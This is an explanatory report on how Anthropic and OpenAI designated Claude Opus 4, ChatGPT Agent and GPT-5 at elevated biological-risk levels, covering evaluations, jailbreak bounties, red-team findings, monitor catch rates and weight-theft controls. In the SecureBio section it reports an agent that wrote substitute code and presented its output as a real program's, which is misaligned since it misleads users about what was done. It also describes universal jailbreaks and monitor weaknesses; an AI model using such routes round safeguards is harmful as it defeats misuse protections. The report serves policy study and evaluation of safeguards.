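Slower, more powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards, within Anthropic's limits on privacy and data retention. Their results show how often harmful exchanges get past the live filter and how often it blocks harmless ones. Anthropic also removes users who keep trying to jailbreak the model and pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

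Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays people who report universal jailbreaks. It offered between $1,500 and $26,000, with more for jailbreaks that covered more questions and left more of the model's ability intact. Anthropic calculated that the top reward would come to $520 an hour for a skilled attacker who needed 50 hours. A first round, run with the security company HackerOne, tested the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before the launch. By launch day the programme had paid one researcher $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic then fixed.

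Anthropic expected to fix many weaknesses within 1 to 10 days by adjusting the classifiers, but a more fundamental flaw could take weeks or months. One method is to have a language model write many variations on a known attack, then train a classifier to recognise them. This works well on attacks that resemble the original and less well on others.

Some biologists have legitimate reasons to request information that the classifiers block. Anthropic therefore exempted certain organisations from part of the filtering after manually checking that they were genuine, had basic security and had followed its rules in the past. It kept monitoring them and could switch the filters back on.

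Whether these protections met the standard depended on how it was interpreted. The policy requires Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Anthropic took this to mean that it must identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that a stricter reading could require it to guard against unlikely paths too, or to stop every attempt. It defended its own reading by saying that almost anyone could use a universal jailbreak when it made the commitment, and that the standard was meant to end that situation. This reading is reasonable, but Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged its own compliance.

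The largest body of published evidence came from a public challenge on an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first question, only four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours each. That challenge concerned chemical weapons, while the classifiers on Opus 4 covered biology. The deployed classifiers were also smaller, and Anthropic had set a lower target for wrongly blocked requests. These changes made the classifiers cheaper and less irritating to use, but Anthropic warned that both may also have made them weaker. Outside testers at the research organisation FAR.AI reported at launch that they had got past the deployed classifiers in a six-hour test.

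Anthropic's main analysis also set aside attackers who quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone. The company said it had no confident view of how likely that was. Its own uplift trial suggests the possibility deserves some weight, since participants had at most two days with Opus 4 and still wrote much better plans than the control group. The classifiers would hinder these attackers too, but Anthropic's argument that the classifiers are sufficient assumes attackers need help for longer.

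### Protections against theft

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Many were standard practice at other security-conscious companies, such as allowing only approved software to run on staff computers and requiring extra review of changes to sensitive code.

An employee who needs access to the weights must now use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission is temporary. An outsider who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

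Anthropic described its limits on outbound data as more specific to protecting a model. They work because the weights of a large model take up a lot of storage, and they would hardly slow the theft of a short document. If, for illustration, the weights filled one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second. With a limit of 10 megabytes a second, the same theft would take about 28 hours, which would give security staff time to notice the unusual traffic and block it.

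In May 2025 these limits were still preliminary. Anthropic expected to lower them until even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed. It thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

The security standard covers attacks by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, some insiders, and state programmes that attack many targets with familiar methods. It excludes states that single out Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and other insiders. Anthropic excluded those states and non-state groups because it thought a model at this level should not add much to the harm they could already do. Perrigo reported that the company still considered itself vulnerable to attack by nation states.

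Security and related work occupied 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees, just inside the 5 to 10 percent that its policy had estimated.

### What the protections cost

In its announcement, Anthropic described the extra computing as "moderate" without giving a percentage. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new AI models, guessed that it was around 1 percent. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate requests. It said it had reduced such errors considerably since the research stage and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic, but the announcement gave no error rate. When Mowshowitz asked readers for examples, he received a few, including one set off by a joke about a drug laboratory and another by scientific documents.

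In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had been able to implement ASL-3 on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". The costs probably stayed low partly because the filter was narrow. Most users never asked about the small part of biology it covered, and those who did could switch to Sonnet 4.

### Reactions at launch

Perrigo, writing in TIME, called the release the first real test of Anthropic's policy. Claude was then earning more than $2 billion a year, and the company argued that the policy gave it a commercial reason to build safeguards on time, because without them it could not release new models and would lose customers. Perrigo pointed out that Anthropic would face no outside penalty for breaking the policy, except perhaps damage to its reputation. Kaplan said Anthropic had made jailbreaking "very, very difficult", but did not claim that the protections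 were perfect.

Other coverage stayed close to the company's account. A CNBC story carried by NBC DFW repeated that the measures were a precaution. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) highlighted the filter and the outbound limits.

Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for acting before it had conclusive evidence, arguing that a company that may soon need stronger protections should already have them. He thought that if Anthropic later found Opus 4 did not need ASL-3, lowering the protections would be a sign that the policy worked, because a company that never takes more precautions than it needs is probably taking too few. He did not expect the filters to stop a determined expert, but he valued them for making attacks harder to carry out and easier to detect.

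Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, was more critical. In 2023 Anthropic had promised that by the time it reached ASL-3 it would define ASL-4, including tests to warn that a model was approaching that level. Lovely found no such tests in the policy then in force. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 version was outdated, and the company later added that the policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic records that it dropped the promise in March 2025 and explains that keeping it would have added unnecessary complexity. It made this change less than two months before it first used ASL-3.

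One reader of Lovely's article wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had only treated Opus 4 as though it needed ASL-3. When a commitment depends on a model having "reached" a level, a precautionary designation leaves it unclear whether the commitment applies.

### The change on insiders

The most serious complaint concerned theft by Anthropic's own staff. The security standard names "internal employees" among the people it guards against, and a footnote explains which employees that means. Anthropic changed the footnote on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Anthropic's earlier wording and its replacement compare as follows:

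| | Version 2.1, from 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, from 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Controls "to mitigate most insider risk" | Controls "to mitigate basic insider risk" |
| Insiders outside the standard | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | No definition in the footnote | Has standing access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access |

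The standard used to exclude employees only if they were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, but the new wording excludes those who meet either condition. "Sophisticated" also now depends little on skill. An engineer with no skill at theft counts as a sophisticated insider if their job lets them request an hour's access to the relevant system.

The day after the launch, critics objected that Anthropic had not said how many people could get such access, which they suspected might be a large share of the technical staff. They also doubted that the company could protect itself from organised criminals without meeting the old standard, because hackers commonly break into an employee's account and use that person's access. Finally, they asked why Anthropic had changed the rule when it did. If Anthropic already could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and its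 security met only the new wording, it may have been breaking its own policy before 14 May, though the critics acknowledged that temporary measures could have kept it within the rules.

Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision" in its version history. According to the policy's changelog, the danger behind the biological threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Anthropic therefore argues that the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the weights make little difference to the risk. It added that its other ASL-3 threshold, on automating AI research, generally does not involve stolen weights either.

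The first part of this answer is reasonable, since using a published jailbreak takes much less effort than stealing the weights. But if someone posted stolen weights online or sold them widely, many people would have a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix that as it can fix a jailbreak. The critics made a similar point, adding that people may steal a valuable model for reasons unrelated to weapons.

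How much the change weakened Anthropic's security is harder to determine, because requiring a second person to approve access also hinders a dishonest employee, whatever the footnote commits Anthropic to. The timing was more clearly damaging, since Anthropic relaxed the requirement, which it had set in advance, only eight days before the release. Mowshowitz, who had praised the designation, agreed with the critics on this point.

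The footnote came up again when critics asked about theft by people at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models. Anthropic replied that the May change had addressed the concern. The critics concluded that senior people at those companies might also count as sophisticated insiders, although this is not obvious from the policy.

### ASL-3 after Opus 4

ASL-3 became the standard level for Anthropic's most capable models. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic named Sonnet 4 as its most capable model under ASL-2 alone, which meant that every more capable Claude model, up to Opus 4.6, had ASL-3 protections. Anthropic applied the same protections to Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 later in 2026.

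Anthropic does not seem to have published a final conclusion on whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In February 2026 it wrote more generally that some models had clearly approached its thresholds but that it remained substantially unsure whether they had passed them, citing biology as an example. In another report that year, quoted by WDBO, Anthropic described Opus 4 as "well below" the level at which it could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. That description does not settle the question, because ASL-3 concerns help to novices.

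Anthropic's wording became firmer for newer models. It "treated" Opus 5 as having CB-1 capability, its 2026 name for roughly the same novice-level threshold. It wrote that it "judged" Mythos 5.1 to have that capability, though with some uncertainty.

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. But it remained uncertain for a long time, and a designation made because it could not rule out a risk turned out to be weak evidence for anyone else. Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026, along with the political climate and the difficulty of meeting the highest security levels alone.

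The rewritten policy keeps ASL-3 as the name for existing protections but no longer lists the controls that future levels will require. Anthropic had found such lists too rigid and now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the remaining risk. By version 3.4, in July 2026, the novice threshold covered only chemical and biological weapons. For models that reach it, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections it had called provisional in May 2025, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. For models that could help to develop new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses.

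The filters also grew much broader for some models, disrupting researchers far more than they had in 2025. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5, a more capable 2026 model, because it feared that skilled attackers could disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz described the range of questions that sent users to the older Opus 4.8 as "sometimes comically" broad.

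From May 2025 to April 2026, the original safeguards' biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in August 2026. A Benzinga story carried by Webull reported that the company had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

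## ChatGPT Agent: OpenAI's first High designation in biology

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and chemistry. ChatGPT Agent combines deep research, the report-writing system that OpenAI had rated Medium in February, with Operator, which controls a web browser for the user. It can also run code and read a user's files and email. The underlying model is from the same family as o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in April.

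According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It still designated the model High as a precaution, as its Safety Advisory Group had recommended. The designation also covers chemistry, although the tests were mostly about biology. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones and uses the biology results as an indicator for both.

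### The argument from small steps

OpenAI applied its safeguards for a High model to ChatGPT Agent without waiting for a test result that clearly showed the model had crossed the threshold. It argued that its previous models were already on the cusp of High and that ChatGPT Agent was a little more capable. Each recent gain might look minor by itself, but the company believed that several could together carry a model over the threshold.

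Anthropic had described the same danger in May, when it warned of a "frog-boiling effect" in comparisons between successive models. Suppose the threshold is 100 on a scale of true ability, tests can be wrong by 4 points either way, and three successive models are at 95, 97 and 99. The tests can't detect a gain of 2 points, so a developer that asks only whether each model is clearly more dangerous than the last will answer no every time, even when the next model reaches 101, above the threshold.

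The developer can fix this by comparing each model with the threshold instead of with its predecessor. With these numbers, it can clear the model at 95, because even the largest error leaves that model below 100, but not the model at 97.

This creates a difficulty for OpenAI, because the same reasoning seems to apply to o3, which it rated below High. In February, OpenAI wrote in the system card for deep research, which ran on an early version of o3, that its models were on the cusp of High capability in biology. It released the finished o3 in April. On the open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, deep research had scored 28 percent, and OpenAI reported 43 percent for a version of o3 with web browsing and without refusals. OpenAI later lowered the o3 figure, but at the time it looked like a large gain by a model that was already near the High threshold.

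OpenAI does not explain why small gains added up to a precautionary designation in July but not in April. One possible reason is that its safeguards were more ready by July. OpenAI wrote in June that it had put early versions of these safeguards into o3 and other models, and had used what it learned to improve its filters and fix problems in its human review. Another possible reason is that ChatGPT Agent has more tools than o3. Either would be a sensible reason to act in July, but neither identifies a level of capability that the new product had reached.

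The argument's starting point is also hard to check. Before the launch, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* had criticised OpenAI for never explaining how it concluded that its models were on the cusp, or what results would change its mind. Stein-Perlman, who wrote it, thought o3's scores looked more like evidence for dangerous capability than against it. If he was right, the models may have crossed the threshold before July, and OpenAI's reasoning, though sound, would have come late.

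The argument does justify caution near a threshold that nobody can locate exactly. If a model is close to the threshold, a small gain may be enough to cross it, and a test too coarse to detect that gain can't show that the model is still below it. A mistaken designation also does far less harm than failing to notice a crossing could. The developer still has to draw a line somewhere, and its placement will be partly arbitrary.

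OpenAI did not specify the point at which the threshold was crossed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made the designation too early or too late. It is also unclear what would reverse the designation. Any later model at least as capable as ChatGPT Agent inherits it unless a better test, such as a wet-lab trial, shows that the whole series is below the threshold. In August, OpenAI treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as High.

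### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI tested the model on four sets of written questions. It let the model browse the web for some of them and, to measure its full ability, used versions that did not refuse to answer.

| Test | Human baseline | ChatGPT Agent | Compared with earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions, with images | Average of 40% | Above the baseline | No gain |
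| 108 open-ended questions on faulty protocols | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Below both | Highest score |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two | Also between the two |
| Long-form questions on the stages of making a biological threat | None given | Above 20% at all five stages | o3 with browsing also above 20% |

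The virology result is the clearest evidence against a jump in ability, because earlier models had also beaten the human average.

OpenAI reported a new best score on only one of the four sets, the protocol questions, and that result depends on a correction to o3's score. ChatGPT Agent scored below 42 percent, slightly worse than the 43 percent OpenAI had published for o3 in April. In the July card, OpenAI lowered o3's score after removing more of what it calls contamination, cases in which a model can find answers online instead of working them out. The correction was probably right.

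Ho and Berg also had two other doubts about these questions. It is unclear how closely the errors that the test's designers inserted into published protocols resemble the ones people make in a laboratory, and a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. The second doubt matters more for a product that browses the web. An agent that finds the correct protocol online spoils a test of reasoning, but it is also doing what an attacker would want. Removing contamination therefore gives a better measure of what the model understands, but may make the test a worse measure of how much the product helps an attacker.

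The tacit knowledge questions avoid part of this problem because OpenAI wrote them with the biosecurity company Gryphon Scientific and never published them. They cover things known mainly to people who have tried a protocol or who know the researchers in the field. Like earlier models, ChatGPT Agent did better than about four in five individual experts but worse than the experts' consensus answer.

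OpenAI gave human baselines for three of the four sets but no cutoff score for High. On these results alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that nothing important had changed since April.

### SecureBio's assessment

External testing gave better evidence of a change. Eight people at SecureBio, the organisation behind the virology questions, tested a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. According to OpenAI, they concluded that it performed about as well as o3 on most tasks but better on tasks that required finding and comparing many sources. They thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

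SecureBio tested the agent by hand, so the selections of questions were small. Most included "hard" questions, which o3 had answered correctly no more than 3 times in 10 runs, and control questions that o3 always got right. If the agent could do things o3 could not, it should have solved some of the hard ones. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent got the 10 control questions right and the 15 hard ones wrong, just like o3.

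The result was different on World-Class Biology, a very difficult question set written by experienced biologists. SecureBio chose 10 questions that required a thorough literature search, for instance because the answer appeared in only one publication. ChatGPT Agent answered 4 of them correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over 10 runs. OpenAI wrote that the agent "significantly outperformed" o3.

That is strong wording for a difference of two or three questions. If o3 had a 15 percent chance on each question, it would get at least 4 out of 10 right by luck about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any model with slightly different strengths. But it chose the hard virology questions in a similar way, and the agent did no better on those. The agent improved only on questions that need many sources, which is what one would expect if it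 had become better at searching but had learned little new biology.

The agent had mixed results on tasks that required software. It scored perfectly in nearly every run of an exercise on designing DNA fragments. It partly completed an exercise on obtaining a pathogen, avoiding an error that had usually stopped earlier models. In a third exercise, it failed to install a protein-design program, wrote substitute code, and presented the output as the real program's. o3 had done the same after similar failures. This probably makes the agent less useful to novices, the group the threshold is about, because they might not notice the deception.

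Two of SecureBio's virologists, with 6 and 10 years of experience with dangerous human viruses, also questioned the agent for about 10 hours. They found that it cited sources more accurately than earlier models, making obscure publications easier to find. It could also cover background, experimental design and practical advice in response to one request, while earlier models had needed several.

The testing had a serious fault. The agent's behaviour changed while SecureBio was running two of its private tests. It stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores on the selected questions fell below o3's. One of the tests covers practical work with high-risk human pathogens, so it is among the most relevant to the decision. The other covers general laboratory work in molecular and cellular biology. OpenAI disclosed the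 problem but did not report repeating either test, so the results are weak evidence about the agent it released.

### What the experts thought of novices

OpenAI also invited seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to each spend 3 to 5 hours using a version of the agent without refusals. They gave it tasks of their own, rated the results and judged how much it would help people at different levels of training. On average they scored its success at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10.

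The experts found that the agent answered biology questions almost as well as a specialist. It was weaker at tasks that required it to act, partly because of incomplete answers and technical glitches. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes and had substantial potential to help users, especially graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience.

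The experts' verdict on novices was less clear. They thought an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skill and the judgement to recognise bad advice. The agent gave some wrong details that could set back even someone moderately experienced by months and cost thousands of dollars. But the experts also thought the real threat would come from a resourceful novice who kept trying.

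High capability concerns novices, but the experts were most confident that the agent would help people with training. Deep research had also mainly helped trained people in February, though perhaps they now needed less training. The sessions do not show that the agent would get a beginner through the work, but the remark about persistence is a reason not to rule it out.

OpenAI was more confident that the model lay below Critical, its next threshold. Specialists from Signature Science tested whether a version without the safety measures could help design new biological threats. They found that it could summarise the published literature well but gave no significant help beyond existing resources, and they rated none of the conversations Critical.

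### The safeguards

The designation required OpenAI to show that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The staff responsible wrote an internal report, which the Safety Advisory Group used to make its decision, and OpenAI published a summary in the system card. The release of o3 had not required such a report.

OpenAI first described how someone might use the product to cause harm. Like Anthropic, it expected an attacker to need help over weeks or months. It prepared for novices trying to make known threats, whom the High threshold addresses, and for experts who might use the agent to make or modify those threats. The framework did not require protection against experts at this level, but outside specialists had raised concerns about them.

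OpenAI sorted biological requests into three groups. The agent should refuse requests that have almost no use except in making weapons. For work that could serve either medicine or a weapon, it may give general information but no detailed practical help. It may answer basic scientific questions freely. OpenAI trained the model to follow these rules. On difficult prompts written by testers with relevant doctorates, it responded safely 88 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for o4-mini, which was not rated High. On a selection of risky prompts resembling real use, the figures were 97 and 91 percent.

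Two automated monitors check the user's messages, the agent's tool use and its final answers in every conversation. A fast classifier identifies content about biology, and a slower reasoning model then assesses whether that content is safe to show. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96 percent of biological content, and the second monitor caught 84 percent of dangerous content in a set of especially hard examples. About a third of what the second monitor flagged in that set was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more dangerous content.

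The trained model gave unsafe answers to about 12 percent of the testers' prompts, and the two monitors together would catch about 80 percent of such answers. If the training and the monitors failed independently, roughly 2.4 percent of these prompts, or about one in 40, would produce an unsafe answer that reached the user. In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had told Axios that even one failure in 100,000 would not be good enough.

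The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI because it chose the test prompts for their difficulty, and an earlier version of the monitor had already failed on some of them. The rate in ordinary use should be much lower. But an attacker would also choose hard prompts, and a prompt that gets past the model may also be more likely than average to get past the monitors. The figures support OpenAI's claim that it had built several useful barriers, though they fall well short of Heidecke's standard.

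Account enforcement is meant to catch misuse that the other safeguards miss. Automated systems and human reviewers look for users who seek help with biological weapons, and OpenAI can ban them or, in extreme cases, inform the police. To test the process, OpenAI put two days of its testers' conversations through the normal review, and the reviewers banned every tester who had been active. The process therefore did well against people who make many forbidden requests in a short time. OpenAI also described measures against users who return under new accounts, but it reported no test of someone who spreads requests over several accounts or several months.

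The company also set up a team to repair weaknesses quickly and a bug bounty for selected researchers who find universal jailbreaks.

### Testing the safeguards from outside

OpenAI recruited 16 people with relevant doctorates who had tested its biological safeguards before. They submitted 179 sets of conversations for review, and 16 of these exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI wrote that it had either fixed the cause of each one or decided on review that the content was allowed. It did not say how many fell into each group. In 25 cases, the testers complained that the agent had refused something harmless.

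Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested the safeguards before launch. OpenAI gave the UK institute access to the monitors' written reasoning and the text of its policy, which an ordinary attacker would not have. The institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI reported that it had patched all of them. When OpenAI published the card, it had not yet sent the institute the updated system for another round, so the institute had not confirmed that the patches worked. The card describes no separate findings by the US center.

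The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses, none of which defeated all the layers of safeguards. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools. Even so, FAR.AI considered the agent more resistant to biological misuse than the other models it had tested in a comparable way.

OpenAI also tested whether novices could get dangerous information from the finished product. It hired contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering, but not biology, and gave each of them two one-hour quizzes about making biological weapons. They could use search engines for one quiz and had ChatGPT Agent available for the other. One quiz concerned abrin, a plant toxin, and the other anthrax. The average scores, with 95 percent confidence intervals, were:

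| | Without ChatGPT Agent | With ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect. It had designed the study to detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, or about 14 points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz, judging from the published intervals. The study is fair evidence that the effect was smaller than that, but a moderate effect is still possible because the abrin results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

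The participants used the product with its safeguards on, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether the model had reached High. The agent may have refused to help, or it may have offered little more than a search engine would. Testing a third group with an unrestricted version could have helped distinguish these explanations. Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, which found a much larger gain, had used models without safeguards and given participants up to two days.

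OpenAI nevertheless relied on the quizzes for an important part of its safety argument. It acknowledged that a user might gradually collect dangerous information by asking many questions that each look harmless, but it judged this risk to be low because the novices had gained little. However, the novices had only an hour, and OpenAI's own account of the threat involves weeks or months of work.

### Protection against theft

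OpenAI wrote much less about preventing theft of the model. It listed access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outbound data, monitoring, and teams that look for intruders and disloyal employees. The list closely follows one in its June announcement. Unlike Anthropic with ASL-3, OpenAI did not specify which attackers these measures should stop.

As with Claude, the filters and account bans would not apply to a stolen copy of the model. OpenAI had also built a version without refusals for its tests, and anyone who stole it would not need a jailbreak. OpenAI counted protection of this version among the main parts of its case, but outsiders have almost no information with which to assess that protection.

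### Responses to the launch

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the decision on social media. He wrote that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", although the company could not be sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on how few people have the knowledge and laboratory skills. An agent without safeguards could help more people gain that knowledge.

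Barak also rejected the view that models only provide what people could find through a search engine. That may have been true in 2024, he wrote, but was "definitely not true today". His claim is stronger than the published evidence. SecureBio and the seven experts gave reasons to think the agent saves time and finds obscure material, but OpenAI published no experiment comparing novices using the unrestricted agent with novices using a search engine. Barak may have been relying on results that OpenAI kept private.

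Some press coverage presented the precautionary designation as a finding. Nolan's article in Fortune quoted OpenAI's uncertainty accurately, but its headline said the agent had the ability to aid bioweapons development, and its text said the High rating meant the model can meaningfully help novices. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) was more careful about the uncertainty but gave designing a virus as an example of the harm. The High threshold concerns known threats, and the specialists who tested the agent on new designs had found that it did not help significantly.

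In *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, the newsletter Transformer credited OpenAI with taking precautions but objected that the public was relying on the "good graces" of AI companies. xAI had released Grok 4 the week before without publishing any safety information. Transformer was more encouraged by the British institute's part in the testing, which it believed was the first time a government body had directly helped make a model safer.

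The most detailed criticism came from AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's project on the safety practices of AI companies. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) describes two ways to argue that a model is safe: it lacks dangerous abilities, or it is safe despite having them. OpenAI used the first argument for o3 but the second for ChatGPT Agent, so a failure of the safeguards now undermines the case for releasing the model.

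Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI had published a reasonable plan against misuse and decent evidence that the safeguards were fairly robust, though not a complete safety case. He was more worried about theft of the model. OpenAI seemed to believe that it met its own security standard for High models but had not explicitly said so. He guessed that its protection was slightly above the second of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, though this is hard to check. He thought the third level was appropriate because criminals might steal a model and spread it widely.

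The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, responded more warmly. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and for publishing so much about its tests, and hoped other developers would do the same. She left open how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would notice a malicious user.

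Teran also asked how OpenAI would choose the scientists allowed to use a less restricted version. At launch, OpenAI had only a plan to give vetted users in fields such as biodefence detailed answers on sensitive biology while still banning weapons work. By June 2026, the company was offering a specialised biology model to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026).

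## GPT-5 and gpt-oss: opposite decisions in the same week

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and run, and concluded that they were below High capability in biology. Two days later it launched GPT-5 and treated its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High. Yet gpt-5-thinking performed at about the level of o3 in tests, and OpenAI still placed o3 below High. OpenAI had also trained a copy of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could make it, and that copy performed at about o3's level in some outside tests.

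### Readiness as a reason

GPT-5 combines a fast model for most questions with gpt-5-thinking, the successor to o3, for harder ones. In the introduction to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence of High capability but was taking a precautionary approach, the same reason it had given for designating ChatGPT Agent as High capability three weeks earlier.

OpenAI gave a different reason in the card's biology section. It wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of High capability, and that the designation was "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates to gpt-5-thinking", since those updates might be more capable.

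Doubt about GPT-5's current capabilities and readiness for more capable updates are easy to confuse as reasons for precaution because they lead to the same safeguards. A laboratory trial showing that novices gained nothing from GPT-5 would have resolved the doubt about the model OpenAI was releasing. It would not have affected the readiness argument, because a later update could still cross the threshold.

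GPT-5's designation is therefore only partly precautionary in the sense that Claude Opus 4's was. Both companies wanted their protections running early, but Anthropic decided this before it had its test results, while OpenAI made readiness its main reason for the designation after seeing its own.

OpenAI's framework already commits it to start work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross a threshold, so preparing for a more capable model does not obviously require a High designation. But safeguards that exist only in a test environment are unproven with real users, and GPT-5 added a new kind of user. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High that other companies could build into their own products through OpenAI's programming interface (API). OpenAI often cannot tell whether a suspicious API request comes from the developer or from one of the developer's customers.

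OpenAI gave developers a way to label each end user with an identifier. If OpenAI detects repeated requests for harmful biological information, it can recommend that a developer use the identifiers, and it may withdraw access from any developer who refuses. OpenAI can also hold back an answer until its monitor has checked it. Developers need time to adapt their software to rules like these, which is a practical reason to introduce them before an update makes them urgent.

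The other safeguards largely came from ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI used the same two automated monitors and did not test them again for GPT-5. But it trained gpt-5-thinking to give a safe, general answer where a detailed one could be dangerous, instead of choosing between full help and refusal. On difficult prompts from testers with relevant doctorates, the model responded safely 92 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for o3. Outside testers still found ways past some of the safeguards. One method defeated every layer, and OpenAI was patching it when it published the card.

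OpenAI had already built most of the safeguards, so the designation probably required little extra work. That makes the decision easier to defend but also less informative. A developer that expects to keep improving its models could cite readiness as a reason to designate almost any of them, so outsiders learn little from that reason about how dangerous a particular model is.

### How GPT-5 compared with o3

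SecureBio, which had also tested ChatGPT Agent, ran both models ten times on each of its question sets. It tested the released versions and versions trained not to refuse. The figures are average percentages, and a dash means that the card gives no score:

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-thinking, no refusals | o3, no refusals | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4 | 42.0 | 37.7 | – | 22.6 |
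| The same test, text only | 46.0 | 44.8 | 40.6 | 40.4 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7 | 58.3 | 42.9 | 46.0 | 30.8 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0 | 49.2 | 48.2 | 41.1 | 32.4 |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6 | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.3 | – |

Among the released versions, o3 did better on three tests and gpt-5-thinking on two. Both scored far above the human experts, each of whom had answered a selection of questions tailored to them. (SecureBio also ran xAI's Grok 4, which the section "Developers that made no such designation in 2025" covers.)

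GPT-5's largest lead over gpt-oss, about 7 points, is on molecular biology, between the versions without refusals. On the pathogen test, however, both models' versions without refusals scored much lower than the released versions, even though the released versions rarely refused these questions. Removing the refusals may have reduced accuracy, or the snapshots may have differed in other ways. Either way, the versions meant to show a model's full ability may have understated it.

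SecureBio also found gpt-5-thinking and o3 roughly equal on longer tasks. On a virology design exercise, the two models without refusals scored 0.825 and 0.830 out of 1. On an exercise in programming a laboratory robot, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.15, while o3 and the human baseline both scored 0.22. On one other task, gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than o3. The released version of gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt in these exercises.

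OpenAI's own tests did not show a jump either. ChatGPT Agent still scored highest on the 108 questions about faulty protocols, where every model remained below the median expert, and o3 still scored highest on the tacit knowledge questions. GPT-5 led only on a new test, TroubleshootingBench, where it beat o3 by one percentage point.

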